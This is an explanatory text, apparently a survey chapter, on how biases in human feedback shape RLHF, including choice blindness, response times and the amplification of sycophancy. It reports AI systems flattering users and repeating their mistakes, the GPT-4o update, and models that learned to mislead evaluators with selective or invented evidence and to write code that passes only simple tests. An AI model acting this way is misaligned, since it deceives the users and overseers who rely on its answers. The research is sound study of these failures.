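Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the learner has a record of which two responses the annotator received, but it has no record of whether she read both. If she skims the second response and misses a correction near its end, she gives the same kind of label as someone who read the correction and thought it unimportant.

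### Ratings and rankings

Preference reversals are easy to look for in feedback on language models because developers collect both ratings and comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had annotators rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, pick the better of two responses or declare a tie. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison. The two formats led to the same verdict on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 42% of the 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5.

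In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats had opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by GPT-3.5. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

For people, the conflict between ratings and rankings may be little more than ordinary disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's rankings with the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. If we score people's ratings against their rankings in the same way, agreement is 63.1%. Changing the format therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. Pairs with conflicting verdicts were also closer in quality, as we would expect if noise caused many of the conflicts. But noise can't be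 the whole explanation if annotators look for different things in each format. In one example from the paper, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for density.

The format seemed to matter more when the group evaluated trained systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model. Human judges compared the selected responses with those of a reference model on 553 instructions. Without selection, the small model won 33.9% of the comparisons. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on rankings raised it to 45.1%. When the judges rated responses instead of comparing them, the gains were 5 points with the first reward model and 4.3 with the second, too close to favour either. A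 developer's choice of reward model could therefore depend on whether the judges rated or compared the responses.

### Wording and instructions

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects annotators' ratings, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning. In 281 cases where one person had rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

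Three pairs of prompts are weak support for a general conclusion, and the reactor case could reflect a failure to understand the technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several possible causes of such answers. An annotator may have no opinion, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*, or her preference may depend on what she notices. Annotators may also understand the task differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so asking the same question again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

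A defender of the standard model can reply that a constructed preference is still worth learning. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and the Boltzmann model represents it well. Ghafouri and colleagues largely accept this for preferences that vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind. However, a developer can estimate the 75% only by asking in many contexts. A typical project uses one interface and one set of instructions, so any effect they have is a systematic bias in all the labels.

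Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Unstable judgements could therefore make a dataset too permissive. But annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 may also appear more consistent because they have little room to contradict themselves. The group leaves open whether excluding the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

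Survey researchers have dealt with many of these problems before. They define the population they want to describe, test whether people understand the questions as intended, and vary the order of the answers. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, since it collects and aggregates human judgements, and partly content moderation, since it determines what a system may produce. They find that current practice falls well short of survey standards.

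Their analysis also shows that developers often influence the answers on purpose. Companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into one label. These instructions may have good reasons, such as preventing dangerous answers, but the learned objective then partly reflects the company's policy and should not be treated as a measurement of what the public wants. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of it reflects that policy. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

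### Choice blindness

People sometimes fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Petter Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness* in 2005, after an experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

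Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with a typical RLHF task. Each of 50 online workers read 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and picked the better response in each pair. After half of these choices, the worker saw a new page with one response, labeled as their choice, and a request to justify it. In four trials per worker, this was actually the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or the letters A and B.

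Workers reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without objection. Wu classified the justifications by which response they described.

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

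In one trial, a worker had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Language models did the initial classification, followed by a manual check. The reported 95% interval for unnoticed swaps, from 86.2% to 94.2%, was calculated as if the 200 trials were independent, although each person contributed four. The true uncertainty is probably larger, but not by enough to change the main finding that most swaps went unreported.

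The experiment doesn't establish Wu's conclusion that annotators' preferences are too unstable to be a reliable training signal. The swap took place after the workers had submitted their labels, so it couldn't make a label wrong. A worker could pick the better response for a good reason, forget its exact wording after reading many similar texts, and trust a page that presents the other response as her choice. She might still make the same choice if she saw both responses again. In 69 trials, the justification matched the response the worker had originally chosen, which suggests that she remembered something about her reasons.

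In the experiment, as in ordinary annotation, the original label remained unchanged. Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether some workers noticed the swap but said nothing, because annotation platforms record only labels and a silent worker would leave the same corrupted label as one who hadn't noticed. That would be true if the platform also replaced the label.

A better test, which Wu lists as a direction for future work, would show people the same pair twice and count how often they changed their choice. A less direct sign of trouble in the study is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But this is disagreement between people, and doesn't show that any of them would contradict themselves.

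Wu then tested whether language models would do better as judges. Fifteen models chose between responses, and the experimenter then calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could reread their earlier answers, so the task required much less memory than the human version. When the earlier answer gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time. Most models gave in when the experimenter openly disagreed with them, but that shows they were ready to agree more than that they failed to recall their choice.

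### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the last part of the study, Wu tested how much damage wrong labels would do by training reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly flipping a proportion of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when wrong labels made up 16% of the training data for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

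Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the annotators, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who monitored only accuracy might not notice that the model trained on 30% flipped labels ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels.

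The two measures diverge largely because accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, which random flips don't change until half of the labels are wrong. If a reward model matched the label frequencies exactly, flipping 15% of the labels would halve a true gap of 3, and flipping about 23% would halve a true gap of 1. Smaller gaps aren't necessarily harmful, because a developer could compensate by reducing eta if all the gaps shrank by the same factor.

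Wu therefore also tested the reward models by *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. The benefit of selection declined as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, when random flipping removes all the information from the labels. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N, because the highest of 64 scores is on average above the highest of two, whether or not the scores reflect quality. Since a reward model evaluated the selected responses, the experiment didn't measure whether people would have found them worse.

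None of these tests links the corruption to choice blindness. Wu chose the percentages and flipped the labels by computer, and the human study didn't estimate how many real labels are wrong. The 91% rate of unnoticed swaps doesn't show that 91% of real labels are wrong, or even that at least 16% are.

Wu's most relevant condition flipped labels on the pairs where the reward model scored the two responses most similarly, since annotators' preferences are probably least stable there. Flipping the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the learned signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it mostly intact. However, Wu flipped every label in the close group, which would require annotators to be consistently wrong about hard cases. An annotator who can't decide between two close responses should pick the worse one about half the time.

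### What response times add

Psychologists use *evidence accumulation* to model how people construct a choice over time. Its simplest common form is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to the study of memory in 1978. In this model, a person deciding between A and B keeps a running total that starts at 0. Evidence for A pushes the total up and evidence for B pushes it down, with random fluctuations. She chooses A if the total reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a.

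The average speed at which the total moves towards A is v, which measures how strongly she prefers A. The threshold a measures her caution, since a higher threshold makes her wait for more evidence. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. The first equation is the Boltzmann choice model again, with v as the reward gap and 2a as the rationality parameter. Choices alone again reveal only the product av, but the second equation depends on a and v in a different way.

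| Caution, a | Preference, v | Chooses A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |
| 1 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6 | over 99.9% | 0.17 |

The people in the second and third rows make the same choices, but the more cautious one takes four times as long. We can recover her parameters by counting each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. She chooses A 73% of the time, so her average choice is 0.46. This average equals tanh(av), so av is 0.5. Dividing the average by her mean time gives v / a, which is 0.125. Multiplying av by v / a gives v² = 0.0625, so v is 0.25 and a is 2.

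In the last two rows, both people choose A almost every time. A learner couldn't tell from only a few dozen choices whose preference is stronger, but the second person decides in half the time. Response times are therefore most useful for easy comparisons, where choices alone give little information about how strongly someone prefers one option.

In 2024, Shen Li and colleagues used the ratio of average choice to average response time to build a learner that searches for a person's favourite option. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, it found the best option within a fixed amount of time more often than a learner that used only choices. In 2025, Ayush Sawarni and colleagues proved a related result about reward models. Their bound on the learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner uses only choices, but polynomially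 when it also uses response times. This is because annotators make too few mistakes for the learner to estimate a large reward gap from choices alone. When the gap is 6 and beta is 1, they pick the worse response only about once in 400 comparisons, while every comparison gives the learner a response time.

These results assume that the learner can measure the time people spend deciding. For long texts, people spend most of the recorded time reading, which depends on the text's length and their reading skill, and some of the time may go to interruptions. A developer would have to estimate the time spent on reading and interruptions and subtract it. Paying annotators per task could also lower their thresholds, although the model can represent that as a change in the parameter *a*.

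The simple model doesn't correct for framing or decoys. If a worse copy of A makes A look better, v increases, so annotators choose A more often and faster, and the learner becomes more confident in a preference that the display created. More elaborate versions can represent the cause. In 2001 Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend reproduced the decoy effect with a model that gives each option its own running total and lets the options compete, with similar ones competing more strongly. A learner could in principle fit such a model and estimate what annotators would have chosen without the decoy, but only if the dataset recorded every response shown, not just the chosen and rejected ones.

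## Agreement preferred to accuracy

One systematic bias in annotators' labels is a preference for responses that agree with the user. When a user says something false, an annotator may prefer a response that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. A language model that learns from such labels can become *sycophantic*, affirming the user's beliefs even when this conflicts with the facts or with good judgement. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so researchers can measure sycophancy only if they know which claims are false.

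### A taste for agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

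To find out whether annotators reward this behaviour, the group had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward gap is a weighted sum of these differences. It predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, however, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses when other features were equal.

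Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so the test mainly measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them. The falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates.

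*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement by having a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The table compares preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment collects judgements from annotators in five countries.

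| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference is harmless. In HH-RLHF the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 for an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment the gap for such invalid claims was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred pushback. Chatbot Arena had the opposite pattern, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims and 14.2 for valid factual ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. They add that a reward model trained on many examples of deserved agreement might still learn to reward agreement in general.

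### Confidence and polish

Annotators who can't easily check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

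The researchers then instructed language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone and carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raises ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

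*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the effect of training more directly, by comparing people's judgements of the same model before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. After the model was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

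In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness. Here the reward was automated, with full marks for any program that passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its code was less readable.

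These experiments used small models and put evaluators under time pressure, so the figures may not apply to careful experts judging current systems. But they show that rising approval is poor evidence of rising accuracy when people lack the time to check.

### How training magnifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a trait such as agreement more common. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which reweights the starting model's responses by

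w = exp(reward / eta)

(Their paper uses beta for 1 / eta, so a larger beta there means stronger optimisation.)

Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. If we take all averages on the right over the starting model's responses, then

average of g after training = average of (g × w) / average of w

Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in g = covariance of g and w / average of w

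The average weight is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight. This happens whenever agreeing responses tend to have higher weights than corrections, even if developers never deliberately reward agreement.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, and agreeing responses earn 0.5 more reward than corrections. If we set the reward for a correction to 0 and eta to 1, a correction has a weight of 1 and an agreeing response has a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65. The average weight is 0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.26. When a trait is either present or absent, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference between their average weights. The change is therefore

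0.4 × 0.6 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.26 = 0.12

and agreement rises from 40% to 52%. With eta at 0.25, an agreeing response has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and agreement rises to 83%.

A starting model that is confident about the facts resists this effect because it rarely produces an agreeing response for training to reinforce. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the product of the two shares is 0.0099 instead of 0.24. Shapira and colleagues write that this confidence effectively eliminates amplification, but strong optimisation can overcome this resistance. The next table keeps the reward gap at 0.5.

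| Agreement before training | eta = 1 | eta = 0.25 | eta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in every row, so a small starting share delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. The effect is absent only when the starting model never gives the agreeing response.

Real responses of each kind vary in reward, which makes it harder to predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Under light optimisation, only the average rewards matter. As eta falls, a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh all the others. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% earn 2. Agreement has the higher average reward, and with eta at 1 the share of agreeing responses rises from 40% to 53%. With eta at 0.25, the high-scoring corrections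 outweigh the other responses, and the share falls to 11%. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing responses score exceptionally well.

The result for best-of-N selection is similar, but the weight depends on a response's rank. If q is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response, selection makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with q^(N−1).

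### When annotators tilt the reward

The formula for w takes the reward as given, so it doesn't explain why agreement would earn more. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference to *mixed pairs*, in which an annotator compares an agreeing response with a correction. If P is the share of annotators who choose the agreeing response, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of log(P / (1 − P)). They define labeller bias as

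B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the learner has unlimited data, B equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. When B is positive, light optimisation therefore increases agreement. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if 62% of annotators chose the agreeing response in each mixed pair.

A majority for agreement isn't always enough. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is

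0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

The learned reward slightly favours correction because the Bradley-Terry model treats the lopsided defeats as evidence of a very large gap.

The connection is weaker still if annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. B then guarantees a higher average learned reward for agreement than for correction only when it is large compared with the model's errors on mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the average learned reward is 0.07 lower for agreement than for correction.

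Annotators can be biased towards responses that agree with whoever wrote the prompt, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate won't remove the bias. An annotator might reward one response for agreeing with a user who favours a policy and another for agreeing with a user who opposes it. Annotators may do this because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think they are choosing the accurate response.

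If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, the bias should be strongest when people label responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this and suggest that using independent labellers would produce less sycophantic reward models. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its users vote on answers to their own prompts. But Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its users, prompts and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A better test would have prompt writers and independent labellers judge the same responses.

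### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

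The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when she suggested an answer herself.

The group then separated the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement from the rest, and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model's responses. As N increased, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The group also found that a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before.

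The best-of-N result is partly built into the test, because the reward model that sorted the prompts also selected the responses. The result still shows that the bias towards agreement carries over from one language model's responses to another's. The estimate of 30–40% is less certain. The instructions could have changed the style of the responses as well as their accuracy, and a reward model may simply prefer an encouraging tone. Some prompts also had no false claim to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

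On the other 60–70% of prompts, the average reward mostly favoured correction. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Selecting the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy in an earlier Claude model. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. The same reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompts and the starting model's tendencies.

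### A penalty on agreement

Developers could counter the tilt by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

penalty = eta × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections)

If the result is negative, the penalty is 0, because training already favours correction. In the example with a fixed reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for any eta, which cancels the gap, so agreement stays at 40%.

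Many other changes to training could also keep agreement at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one produced with this penalty has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty changes the balance between responses that agree and responses that correct, but keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same as under ordinary RLHF, so improvements in clarity or formatting can survive.

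The penalty preserves whatever sycophancy the starting model had, and agreeing with a false claim 40% of the time is still a poor result. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement, and identify which of the user's claims are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The model may also learn to exploit the program's errors, for example by expressing support too subtly for the program to recognise.

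Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a preference for agreement contributed to a public failure at the company in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

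The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. It also believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points higher than agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 2 points higher than corrections. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, agreement earns more when user feedback has more than a fifth of the weight.

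The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

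OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly given good results. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because users who reward agreement with a thumbs-up are likely to reward it in a trial too.

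Experiments with users support this concern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a sycophantic model's responses more highly, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

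OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy before release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help when people come to regret a flattering answer, but not when they never discover that the answer was wrong or when the system changes what they approve of.

### Agreement from other sources

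The amplification theorem assumes that training finds the exact solution to the RLHF objective, and the results on labeller bias assume unlimited comparisons. In practice, training stops short of the exact solution, and reward models have limited data and capacity. A policy can also find responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Any of these could change whether sycophancy increases, and by how much.

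Sycophancy doesn't come only from biased labels. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it held the answer only weakly to begin with. The paper argues that training after the initial stage changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how strongly a user's claim influences it. A rise in changed answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to value agreement.

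Developers can also introduce a preference for agreement without human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony were to favour responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The group then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a language model as the judge. For each quality, they rewarded the quality in one version of the training and its opposite in another.

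After 1,000 training steps, the versions that rewarded these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, as expected if optimisation was amplifying a bias in the reward. However, the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the differences went in both directions.

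Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message that invited undeserved agreement. When the profile matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone can't explain the rise. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit undeserved agreement, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

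## Whether a learner can infer the bias from choices

A developer can penalise undeserved agreement only after someone has discovered that annotators favour it. Other corrections also start from a known bias. The learner that inferred Alice's taste for the vegetarian cafe, for instance, already had an equation for present bias. But people have many biases that nobody has written an equation for, so it would be useful if a system could infer biases and preferences together from choices alone.

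Guessing the wrong bias can cause harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has fallen for the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that modeled only present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

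### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine them, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

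For example, Nadia spends the morning writing a report instead of browsing the web, and at lunch she chooses cake over salad. Most of us would guess that she values her work and her health but gives in to temptation at lunch. The table compares this intended explanation with four others. The last column shows what an assistant would try to bring about if it believed each explanation.

| Explanation | Reward for writing, browsing | Reward for salad, cake | How Nadia chooses | Assistant's aim |
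|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Better option in the morning, worse one at lunch | writing, salad |
| Rational planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the higher reward | writing, cake |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Writes and eats cake whatever the rewards are | none |
| Reversed planner | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the lower reward | browsing, salad |
| Intended, with both parts reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worse option in the morning, better one at lunch | browsing, cake |

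All five explanations predict exactly what Nadia does, yet an assistant could aim for any of the four combinations of activity and food. The indifferent planner also proves the theorem, because it ignores the rewards and would still fit if we replaced its zeros with any numbers.

Watching Nadia for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the learner already knows what she would do in every possible situation. If she were perfectly rational, a learner could resolve most of the ambiguity about her rewards by observing her in enough different environments, but those observations can't separate her rewards from her biases.

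An assistant also cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Adapting a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the assistant follows, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose Nadia's rewards for salad and cake could each be anywhere from −1 to 1. An assistant that always brings salad could lose her 2 units. One that flips a coin could still lose her 1 unit on average, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

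### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory when many fit the same data, and doing the same here might seem to work, because the intended explanation of Nadia's day seems simpler than one in which she is trying to fail at everything.

They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any planner and reward that fit Nadia's behaviour into a program for that behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. The rational, indifferent and reversed explanations are only slightly longer than that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. The indifferent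 one, for instance, just adds "do this whatever the rewards are".

The intended explanation is probably longer because it must also specify which of Nadia's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. They point out that even a well-known bias such as anchoring takes a lot of detail to describe, since its strength varies between products and between people. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so an explanation has to include many assumptions that the behaviour doesn't determine.

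Even if the conjecture is wrong and human psychology has a short description, the last row of the table is still a problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters, so the intended explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length. A learner therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what Nadia wants from what she wants to avoid.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the bad explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally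 complex rules out the rational, indifferent and reversed explanations, but a learner could still use one of them for half of Nadia's decisions and another for the rest.

### Information from outside the behaviour

The theorem applies to a learner whose only assumption is that simpler explanations of people's behavior are more likely. People regularly infer one another's goals and often agree about them, so they must be using further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake, and conclude that a learner needs some too. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

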